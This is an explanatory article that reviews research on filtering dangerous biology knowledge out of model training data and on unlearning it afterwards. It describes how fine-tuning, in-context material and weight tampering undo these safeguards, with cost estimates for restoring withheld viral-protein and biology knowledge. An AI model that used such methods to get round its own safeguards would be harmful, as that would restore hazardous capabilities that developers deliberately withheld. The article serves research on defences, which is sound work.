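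A filtered model with circuit breaking added did badly even when its prompt contained the answer. But every defence failed when O'Brien and colleagues combined the two attacks, fine-tuning the model and supplying the abstract in the prompt.

They point out that if a search tool can find the right passage, a person could find it too, so the model may add little. This is true for someone who understands the passage, but a novice who doesn't might still gain a lot from a model that can explain it. AI companies say they are most worried about novices.

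### False documents did not help

Adding false information to the training data might make a model confidently wrong rather than just ignorant. O'Brien and colleagues also tried this. They had Claude rewrite the collection of biology papers in two versions, one with subtle errors that a non-expert would not notice and one with blatant errors, and mixed the rewritten papers into the last phase of training.

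Training the models on false biology papers didn't work as a defense against fine-tuning attacks. It slightly slowed their learning when the test was multiple choice, but on the other tests it made no difference or raised their scores on questions about true biology.

False statements can't have taught the models the correct facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to spot which answers sounded right. They also think that a consistent false account might have been more convincing than the unrelated errors produced by rewriting each paper separately. Another group had earlier planted false beliefs in a model on a smaller scale, so the approach may still work. If exposure to biological vocabulary can raise a test score without adding knowledge, some of the gap in scores between a filtered and an unfiltered model may come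 from vocabulary.

### Anthropic's 33% reduction

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text, and tested them on WMDP questions. They report that filtering reduced harmful capabilities by 33%.

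The scores themselves were 33.7% without the filter and 30.8% with it. The 33% comes from counting only the part of each score above chance:

33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance without the filter

30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance with the filter

(8.7 − 5.8) ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.33

Filtering lowered the score by 2.9 percentage points in absolute terms. Subtracting chance is still reasonable, since nobody should expect a filter to push a score below it. Corrected for guessing, the scores correspond to knowing about 11.6% of the material before filtering and 7.7% after.

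Chen and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.4 points for each score, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But the relative reduction is much less certain than it looks, because it divides one small number by another. If the 0.4 is a standard error, the true drop could plausibly be from about 1.8 to 4 points, a reduction of between a fifth and almost a half.

By Anthropic's way of counting, the two filters removed fairly similar shares of the knowledge that showed up on the test, 46% for O'Brien and colleagues and 33% for Anthropic. O'Brien and colleagues' drop of 12.9 points on all the WMDP biology questions is far larger than Anthropic's because Anthropic's model had much less of this knowledge to begin with. Anthropic's model scored 33.7%, well below what always choosing the longest answer would score on WMDP's biology questions, so it either has very little knowledge or is bad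 at taking tests. Its result is therefore weak evidence about models with enough knowledge to be worrying.

The two groups also had slightly different aims. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from papers closely related to the test questions and were willing to lose a lot of harmless text. Chen and colleagues looked for text that was actually harmful and chose a threshold at which no score on their tests of useful ability fell significantly. A very precise filter for dangerous text would keep much of the harmless knowledge that WMDP tests, so WMDP may understate what Chen and colleagues' filter removed.

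Choosing a classifier was harder than the tests suggested. Chen and colleagues had no labelled examples of harmful documents, so they had language models write some. On this artificial test set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions about what counts as harmful, did best, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96 out of 1. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. Running Sonnet over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so they tried screening documents with the small model and having Sonnet check the ones it flagged.

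Models trained on data filtered by the combination scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data, while the small classifier worked on its own. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differed too much from the artificial ones, and that written instructions may not capture what makes a document harmful as well as examples do. A developer who picked a filter by its test scores would have picked the wrong one, and would have found out only by training a model on the filtered data.

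Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning or in-context information could restore what their filter had removed. They list both as future work.

### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents is fairly crude. A news story about a flood may contain one paragraph on cholera, and the filter has to keep or discard the whole story. Language models can learn from such fragments. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early model, on text that was almost entirely English, but the model picked up some basic French from phrases that English writers had quoted.

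Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing individual tokens instead. They could not train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to keep models from learning it while still letting them learn biology, a neighbouring subject. Their corpus was FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb.

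Their classifier labels each token as medical or not from the words on both sides of it, since a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or to computer software. To make training examples, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They chose 600 features that responded to medical text and used them to label sample documents. The classifier trained on these labels was small enough to run over the whole corpus with little compute.

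They then tried two ways of using the labels. Loss masking lets the model read a medical token but never trains it to predict that token. Removal also replaces the token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it. Removal left gaps in the text but worked much better.

The labels also showed that whole documents are a poor unit to filter. Only 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, so removing every document that had any would destroy most of the corpus. Rathi and Radford's document filter flagged 18% of documents, and about half of the tokens in those were not medical. At every setting they compared, token filtering removed as much medical knowledge as document filtering while removing less knowledge of biology.

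#### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" from token removal in their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold.

The measure starts from a model's loss, which is a number for how badly it predicts the next token. Rathi and Radford measured the filtered model's loss on medical papers. They then used the results from their unfiltered models to estimate how little computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is the first amount of computing divided by the second:

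slowdown = computing spent on the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so training compute grew with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to a model about 5.5 times smaller. After document filtering, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. After token removal, it did about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, which is tiny even by 2019 standards.

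The smallest models in the main comparison had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure probably depends on extrapolating the curve beyond the models that Rathi and Radford measured. The exact number is therefore unreliable, but extrapolation can't explain a gap as wide as the one between 7,000 and 30.

The 7,000-fold slowdown compares two ways of training from scratch. An attacker would start from the finished model, so the figure does not measure how much more computing they would need to restore the knowledge. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers, the token-removal model needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model as a model treated with a standard unlearning method did. The document-filtering model needed only 1.5 times as many as the unlearned model.

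The filtered models' answers showed that they lacked medical knowledge. They scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering cut the rate of correct answers to common health questions by a factor of at least ten. One model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria" and then got stuck repeating the last word. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on science and humanities questions outside biology, and slightly worse on biology.

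#### Errors and late starts

Rathi and Radford also tested how much a bad classifier matters by flipping some of its labels. A few extra errors made a good filter much less effective but had less effect on a bad one. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold to remove much more text, but the model then needs more training to recover its other knowledge.

Filtering that began 40% of the way through training had about a tenth of the effect of filtering from the start. A developer that finds a problem halfway through a run therefore can't expect to fix it by filtering the remaining text.

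### Why facts are easier to filter than tendencies

Developers have filtered for toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful text, for much longer than they have filtered for dangerous science, and with more mixed results. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models trained by another group, one of them on text without toxic and otherwise harmful material. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the other to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests. It was considerably easier to make it comply by filling the prompt with examples of an assistant doing so.

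*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes models trained on C4, a fairly clean web corpus, mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a message board notorious for abuse. Before any steering, models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic output. But once the researchers had steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on more 4chan text were less toxic, up to a point. The 4chan text seems to have given the models a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made the steering more effective.

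If this were true of all harmful text, filtering out dangerous biology would be a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works differently for knowledge than for propensities, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways, such as insulting people or going along with harmful requests. Precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents. A model that has never read the date of an obscure treaty can't work it out from its grasp of grammar. But rudeness requires no particular fact, so a model can learn it from ordinary novels and arguments.

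Rathi and Radford's models fit this account. They trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. Despite its lack of medical knowledge, the token-removal model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it refused no more of the other questions. Rathi and Radford think it could recognise a medical question just from words it had hardly ever trained on. Toxic text doesn't provide this clue, because most of its words are common elsewhere.

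The document-filtered model did much worse at this, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Filtering whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues and Anthropic both did, may therefore make it harder to teach a model when to refuse, and refusal is the safeguard most companies use.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. Still, O'Brien and colleagues present their explanation as speculation, and the evidence for it comes from comparing models of different sizes, with different filters, under different attacks. A cleaner test would train otherwise identical models on two versions of the same corpus, one filtered to remove a subject and the other to remove a tendency. Many dangerous abilities also fall between the two. Writing malicious software, for example,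 takes some specific facts and a great deal of ordinary programming skill, which no developer would want to filter out.

### Larger models and better tests

All of these models are small next to the ones that worry governments, but there is some evidence that filtering works better as models grow. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the slowdown increased with size for both kinds of filtering. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The subjects removed were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an unusual programming language. As the filtered models grew, they fell further behind the unfiltered models on these subjects and stayed close to them on everything else.

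Roland and colleagues have a plausible explanation. A very small model is still learning how sentences work, which it can learn from any text, so removing virology hardly affects how well it predicts a virology paper. A larger model has already learned general English, so most of its remaining improvement on virology papers has to come from learning virology.

The trend depends on the filter catching nearly everything. Roland and colleagues also trained models with only half of the data labeled, so half of the text on each forbidden subject was treated as ordinary text. The filtered models predicted text on those subjects about as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training, a slowdown by a factor of less than 1.2. This small effect is consistent with the earlier experiments on invented facts.

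Larger models may also be able to learn from the little dangerous material that filters miss. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if a sufficiently capable model can pick up a dangerous ability from a handful of missed examples, or from a few that a search tool supplies. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Where sizes are public, the largest models in the three main studies and in Roland and colleagues' work are all smaller than that. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines another open case, models that learn from protein sequences.

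O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both tested models with multiple-choice questions, which don't measure practical skill. Filtering could damage a model's ability to guide someone through a laboratory procedure more than its scores suggest, because a procedure fails if one step is missing. The damage could also be smaller than the scores suggest, if the model can work around the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford scored written answers, but only about medicine.

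How long the ignorance appears to last can also depend heavily on the measure used. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu after removing the most heavily medical documents, which made up 20% of its tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The largest filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood roughly 3,000 times as many. The largest model also needed slightly fewer tokens than the smallest, so size gave no extra protection on this measure.

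The subjects, models and filters all differ, but the difference in measures probably explains much of the gap. Medical papers share a layout, a style and common phrases, and learning these can greatly improve a model's predictions. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could pick out correct answers about specific facts, which take many more examples to learn. A model can learn what medical writing looks like from a hundred thousand tokens, but that is only about a dozen full-length papers, too few to teach it much medicine.

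## How hard is it to put withheld knowledge back?

When a training corpus can be copied, the text a developer filters out is still available to anyone who wants to train the finished model on it. How long the model goes without that knowledge then depends on how much computing, skill and suitable text the extra training takes.

Reversing the filter on O'Brien and colleagues' language model would take less than $100 of computing, according to a footnote in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body), the University of Oxford and elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues' attacks took 17 hours on two chips, but that time covered four runs, so a single full run would take close to 10 chip-hours and cost about $50.

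That estimate may be slightly too low, because O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as withstanding the whole attack. If they did, $50 covers only the longest attack tried, and a full recovery would cost more. But an attack ten times as long would cost only about $500. Running the filter took nearly 300 times as much chip time as one attack.

The estimate assumes that the attacker already has a suitable collection of text. This is more realistic for some subjects than for others, and very realistic for proteins.

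### Relearning viral proteins for under $80

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. Biologists write each of the 20 common kinds as a letter, so a model can learn from proteins much as it learns from text. The family of protein language models that Maiwald and colleagues studied is trained to predict hidden letters in a protein from the remaining ones. To do this well, a model has to learn which combinations of amino acids occur in real proteins. Researchers can then use it to predict whether a mutation will damage a protein, or which parts of the chain will touch once it folds. The same abilities could help someone design a dangerous virus.

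Developers usually release the weights of these models openly, and the models are small enough for a research group to train. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on the full collection of proteins and others on versions with viral proteins filtered out at four levels of strictness. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, while the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms.

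Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, as it did in the experiments on text. Unfiltered models got much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much on that task (plausible range 13% to 60%), but 99% as much on non-viral proteins. Below 650 million parameters, the filter had no clear effect on the viral task, probably because models that small did poorly on it even without filtering.

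Stricter filters damaged viral predictions more, but with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest and had about 1.6 times the effect. It hardly changed the models' predictions of non-viral proteins. Most of the measured loss came from one family of viruses that the unfiltered models predicted especially well, so the average loss is a poor guide to the effect on other viruses.

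Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld proteins, which restored almost all of the lost performance. The table converts their compute estimates into chip time and cost, using their assumed price of $4 per hour for an H100. It covers a group of viral proteins that was among the slowest to relearn.

| Parameters | Chip time to match the unfiltered model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
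| 8 million and 35 million | 2 minutes or less | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 14–22 minutes | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 3.4–3.8 hours | $14–$15 |
| 3 billion | 12–20 hours | $47–$79 |

On the same assumptions, training the largest model from scratch would cost about $19,000. That is the most protection any filter could give a model of this size while the full data stay public, because an attacker could always train a new model instead. In practice the filter provided less than 1% of that maximum.

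Relearning viral proteins made the models slightly worse at predicting other proteins. At 650 million parameters, this decline was less than a tenth of their improvement on viral proteins, so it would hardly discourage an attacker.

Some of the ability also came back without any of the withheld data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which closed 63% of its original gap on viral mutations and 33% of the gap on a separate set of viral tests. The model had presumably become better at judging mutations in general. An unfiltered model gained even more from the same training, so the filtered one stayed behind. O'Brien and colleagues saw no such recovery when they fine-tuned their language models on Wikipedia, but Wikipedia articles are much less related to the tested subject than non-viral proteins are to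 viral ones.

#### Why the data are easy to find

Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, and the databases record which organism each one comes from, so anyone can find viral proteins with the same labels a developer uses to remove them. Sequences are also measurements in a standard format, so nobody has to judge whether an author understood the subject. For these reasons, Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding and preparing data out of their estimates, but they warn that this may not be reasonable for other kinds of data.

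Their results have other limits. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance. They also trained for less time than the model family's original developers did, and longer training would probably have increased the filter's effect. The family is relatively weak on viral proteins to begin with.

None of the tests measures an ability to cause harm, and no benchmark yet connects scores like these to biological risk. An $80 recovery restores a model's predictions about viral proteins, but using those predictions would still take a great deal of skill and equipment. As a precaution, Maiwald and colleagues kept their models, the withheld proteins and the fine-tuning code private.

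### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

The developers of two well-known biology models have used exclusions of this kind as a safeguard. One is Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, trained on more than 9 trillion DNA letters. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. As they intended, the model predicts the DNA of those viruses badly. Its scores for mutated proteins from human viruses do not correlate with how well the proteins work.

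The announcement, Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025), goes further, stating that the team "ensured that the model would not return productive answers" about these pathogens. This can only apply to the model as released. Arc also published the weights, training code and training data, so anyone with enough computing power can train Evo 2 further on any data they choose.

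In a 2025 experiment that Maiwald and colleagues cite, Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes of the kind that Arc had excluded, and some of the model's dual-use abilities improved. It is unclear how much of the filter's effect this undid, because nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues trained their own models in matched pairs, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, to answer that question.

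ESM3-open is the open version of a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. Users have to describe their intended use and accept a non-commercial licence before downloading the model. These conditions give the company a record of who has the model, but they don't make it harder to fine-tune.

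Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, take Evo 2 as evidence that the make-up of a dataset shapes what a model can do. They conclude that tests of a biology model before release should account for what it might gain from additional data, some of which may be company or government data that outsiders can't inspect. This is good advice for any filtered open-weight model, because its score at release measures what it can do before anyone has tried to improve it, and the developer can't control what happens afterwards.

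### Is data the bottleneck for text?

O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing power is a weak obstacle and expect good text to be harder to get. They suggest, based on the $200,000 spent on WMDP, that a good fine-tuning dataset could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert help.

The two estimates contradict each other less than they appear to. Maiwald and colleagues say that the figure of under $100 covers only computing, that a suitable dataset may not always be available, and that some people can't yet fine-tune a language model. In O'Brien and colleagues' estimate of tens of thousands of dollars, almost all the money would go on data. The full cost is close to the lower figure for proteins, where the data come ready-labelled, but may be nearer the higher one for dangerous knowledge in ordinary prose.

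However, the $200,000 is only a rough guide to what an attacker would spend. It paid for an exam as well as a collection of text. An attacker would not need the exam's thousands of new questions, which pairs of experts checked, or the work that went into keeping hazardous material out. But genuinely dangerous text might need rarer expertise. The price also dates from 2024. Language models did much of the sorting and labelling in the later filtering experiments, and the cost will fall if they can replace more of the experts' time.

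#### What a public corpus leaves undone

A public web corpus contains a lot of relevant text, but nobody has sorted it. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier picked out just under 1% of the text it screened, and the same share of a corpus of hundreds of millions of documents would be millions of pages. The collection they used to attack their models had only about 24,000 papers.

Most of those pages would be poor teaching material. Many would be news reports, lecture notes or abstracts that mention the subject without explaining much. A classifier of this kind estimates only what a page is about, not whether it is accurate or complete. A filter meant to be cautious can still work if it removes a thousand useless pages along with a useful one, but someone who wanted to learn from the removed pages would have to find the useful one.

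O'Brien and colleagues also needed experts to build their filter. They took its word list from WMDP's collection of papers and trained its classifier partly on examples that experts had labelled. The filter therefore depended on the kind of expensive dataset that a public corpus lacks.

The documents that a good filter removes, though, are much closer to a usable dataset than the original corpus. O'Brien and colleagues had good reason not to release the documents they removed. Any developer that filters for dangerous knowledge creates a similar collection and should guard it at least as carefully as the model.

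#### Who pays for the dataset

The best reason to think that data could be an obstacle is that choosing it takes expertise. Someone who can tell a sound technical document from a misleading one already knows much of the subject, so they gain less from a model with the same knowledge. A novice would gain more but would struggle to choose the documents. If each attacker had to build a dataset alone, filtering would be most effective against novices.

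But only one expert has to restore the knowledge and publish the altered weights. After that, a novice would need only to download them. The expert might not mean any harm. A company that develops vaccines, for example, has a legitimate reason to assemble excellent virology text and train an open-weight model on it. The cost of assembling data therefore protects a filtered model only until a capable group has a reason to do the work and is willing to share the result.

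#### What nobody has measured

The effort needed to restore withheld knowledge depends heavily on how good the fine-tuning text has to be. O'Brien and colleagues write that the relationship between the effort put into a hazardous dataset and the effect of fine-tuning on it "is not well understood", and leave the question to future work. Maiwald and colleagues didn't study it either, since their data needed little sorting.

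In O'Brien and colleagues' attack, the fine-tuning text and the test came from the same project and covered the same subjects. This probably made the attack more effective than it would have been with carelessly gathered text. If ten times as much careless text would work equally well, the computing would cost about $500 and finding data would hardly limit an attacker. If careless text barely works in any amount, the filter could withstand attacks by anyone without expert help. The published results are consistent with both possibilities.

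### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI has tested what a well-equipped attacker could do with one of its own filtered models. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", using filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier closed model. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $6 million at the rental price of $2.95 an hour, and anyone who downloads the model can build on that training without paying for it.

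OpenAI has not published what the filters removed or how well they worked. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mention filtering but none gives precise details. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI and worked with them on the filtering experiments, told Goldman (2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*) that the companies keep quiet about pretraining to protect trade secrets and avoid copyright trouble.

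To test the worst case, OpenAI's researchers trained private copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* that the altered models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the capability level at which its safety policy treats a model as seriously dangerous. They also found that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the altered gpt-oss without any special training. OpenAI's internal safety group agreed that the altered model did not reach High, and the company released gpt-oss.

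This is a better test than checking only the model as released, because it allows for the changes an attacker might make, and OpenAI has computing power and skills that few attackers could match. But it shows little about the filter's effect, because OpenAI reported no comparison with an unfiltered gpt-oss. The biology version also trained with web browsing, so it could look up facts that the filter had kept out of pretraining. The result may mostly reflect how well the model could reason about biology in 2025.

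Comparing a release with existing open models is also a weaker test than it sounds, because each release can become the baseline for the next comparison. A long series of releases could each pass by adding little to what is already available, yet together add a lot.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the method before the release. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR (2025) considered six of them urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those six. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not tell METR what they were. Outsiders therefore can't check how close the altered gpt-oss came to those thresholds. The comparison with o3 is not very reassuring either, since METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three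 of four biology tests.

In the review, OpenAI considered only recommendations it could act on within 14 working days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published text. METR reports that this process didn't change its conclusions.

OpenAI did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than its definition allowed, or people who might make the model more dangerous by accident. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model and then releases the new weights for others to build on. The cost of good data also offers the least protection in this case.

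### Do larger models hold out longer?

Filtering would be a more promising safeguard if withheld knowledge became harder to restore as models grew. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more additional training to recover it, measured as a share of their original training. Rathi and Radford, who studied medical text in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, found that larger models needed a smaller share.

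Model size has two opposing effects. A larger model learns more from each new example, which helps the attacker. But filtering also leaves it further behind an unfiltered model of the same size, so it has more to learn. Maiwald and colleagues expected faster learning to outweigh the wider gap, but found the opposite in their protein models. The two groups' results may differ because faster learning matters more for medical text, or because the groups trained their models differently.

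Some of the disagreement comes from measuring recovery as a share of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, so the share rises whenever a larger model needs more tokens to recover. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text. Their largest model was about 30 times the size of their smallest and trained on about 30 times as many tokens, so even if it had needed ten times as many tokens to recover, its share would have been a third of the smallest model's.

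The protein result is also less certain for the largest models. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the computing needed for recovery rose by a factor of between three and six. Each token takes about four times as much computing in the larger model, so the number of tokens needed may not have risen at all. The increase between 150 million and 650 million parameters is much clearer.

For an attacker, the total cost matters more than the share. In the protein experiments, a 20-fold increase in model size, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, raised the total cost of recovery by a factor of 30 to 80. If another 20-fold increase had the same effect, restoring a 60-billion-parameter model would cost between $1,500 and $6,500. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, which include only one training run per size, and Maiwald and colleagues say only that the cost could plausibly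 become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. A few thousand dollars might deter a hobbyist, but a funded group could easily afford it, and training the same model from scratch would cost far more.

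## Can knowledge be removed after training?

Developers sometimes discover that a model contains dangerous knowledge only when they test it after training. It is then too late to filter the training data, because the text has already shaped the model's weights. Unlearning is an attempt to remove the knowledge without retraining the model from scratch.

### Retraining as the standard

The strictest version is exact unlearning. A method achieves it if the resulting model could equally well have come from training on the same corpus without the unwanted text. If D is the corpus and F is the text to forget, the requirement is:

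unlearn F from train(D) = train(D without F)

The equals sign means that nobody could tell from a model which of the two procedures had produced it. The weights on the two sides will still differ, as they do between any two training runs on identical text, because training involves random choices such as the order of the documents.

The obvious way to meet this requirement is to delete F and train again. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes retraining as the gold standard but says it is too expensive for modern language models. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes techniques that reduce the amount of retraining without weakening the guarantee, but a developer has to plan for them before the original training run, and they are still very expensive for large models.

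Approximate unlearning alters the existing model's weights instead of retraining it from scratch, which takes far less computation. For some simpler models, researchers can prove that the result is close to a retrained one. Methods for language models rarely have such a proof, and most only aim to make certain outputs less likely. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop calling this unlearning and use words such as "suppression" or "editing". They have a point, because readers may take "unlearning" to imply a guarantee that nobody has tested.

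Testing whether unlearning worked requires the training corpus. Anyone who has it can remove the material to be forgotten, train a comparison model on the rest, and see whether the unlearned model behaves like it. A replicable corpus is therefore an advantage here, since outsiders can run the check too. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes experiments on two models with published corpora, which let the researchers confirm that the material to be forgotten was not also in the pretraining text. A comparison run would cost about $47,000 for a model on the scale of O'Brien and colleagues', but hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, whose corpus only the developer has.

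### How the approximate methods work

The common methods use two collections of text. The forget set covers the subject the model should lose, and the retain set covers what it should keep.

Gradient difference runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, give its objective as:

total loss = −(loss on the forget set) + (loss on the retain set)

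Training minimizes the model's prediction error on the retain set minus its error on the forget set, so the model gets worse at predicting the forget set while staying good at predicting the retain set. But the error on the forget set can grow without limit, so the training has no natural stopping point and can wreck the model's general fluency. A gentler variant gives the training a definite target by teaching the model to assign equal probability to every possible next token when it reads the forget set.

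Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced along with the WMDP benchmark, works on the model's internal activity. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the activity after each layer is a long list of numbers for each token. RMU picks a random target for that list and trains the model to minimise:

total loss = (distance from the activity on forget text to the random target)² + α × (distance from the activity on retain text to its original value)²

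The number α sets how strongly the training protects the model's other knowledge. If the training works, the later layers receive something close to noise whenever the input concerns the forbidden subject.

Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, trains a model until its activity on harmful text is as unrelated as possible (geometrically, at right angles) to the original model's activity on the same text. It does not use a random target. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) contrasts this with a monitor that halts the model when it detects harmful activity. Anyone running a downloaded model could leave out such a monitor, whereas circuit breaking is part of the weights.

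None of these objectives measures whether the knowledge has been removed from the weights, so a model can satisfy all of them by not using knowledge it still has. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, points out that such methods assume a model's answers to test questions are enough to show what it still knows.

### Hidden or removed?

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal using facts that nobody could deduce, such as that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 rather than 1949. A method has removed this fact if the weights would have turned out the same, apart from random variation, had the true year been 1949. The mutual information between the weights and the year is then zero, so even someone with unlimited skill at reading weights could only guess.

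Nobody can try every way of extracting knowledge from a model's weights, so Deeb and Roger designed a practical test of whether unlearning removes it. They collected facts that could not be worked out from one another, such as the years of various twentieth-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The retraining could not teach the model the remaining answers, so if it got them right more often than chance, they must have still been in its weights after unlearning.

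For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining. This figure slightly overstates how much knowledge remained, because some correct answers would be guesses. For example, if the original model scored 70%, an 88% recovery would be a score of 61.6%, or about 81% of the original knowledge after correcting for guessing.

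Deeb and Roger also increased the strength of RMU until it damaged the model so badly that the model scored only 25% on the material it was supposed to keep. Most of the "forgotten" facts still came back, so weak unlearning does not explain why they could be recovered.

Two of the three methods did much better on invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had added by fine-tuning, with recovery below 35%. Researchers often test unlearning on facts added this way because they know exactly what the model learned and when. Such tests may greatly overstate how thoroughly a method removes knowledge from pretraining, the kind that matters for weapons.

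Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, ran a similar investigation on WMDP's biology questions. By the usual tests, RMU had worked very well, cutting Zephyr-7B's score from 64.4% to 29.9% while lowering its score on MMLU, the broad exam, by only one point. Łucki and colleagues then raised the WMDP score to 64.7%, slightly above the original, without changing the model's weights.

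Łucki and colleagues also trained a version of the model to refuse questions on the subject, and compared it with the RMU model. RMU hid the knowledge more deeply. When the researchers tried to read answers from the intermediate layers, the RMU model scored 31.8% and the refusing model 48.2%. But both models regained their full original scores in the most extensive tests, so the deeper hiding gave no lasting protection.

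In all of this work, a little further training or a change to the model's internal activity restored the knowledge, often without any text that could have taught it to the model.

In the largest comparison, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and then tried to recover its biology knowledge in 11 ways. Five used only prompts, as a customer of a closed model might. The other six tampered with the model itself. The table gives WMDP biology scores for the original model and four of the unlearning methods.

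| Method | After unlearning | Best result from prompts | Best result from tampering | Quality of written answers (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Circuit breaking best balanced forgetting biology and keeping other abilities overall. Prompts raised its biology score by only two points, but tampering raised it by 40. TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, appears to be the exception, but the TAR model could barely write a fluent answer, so its low score probably reflects general damage as well as resistance.

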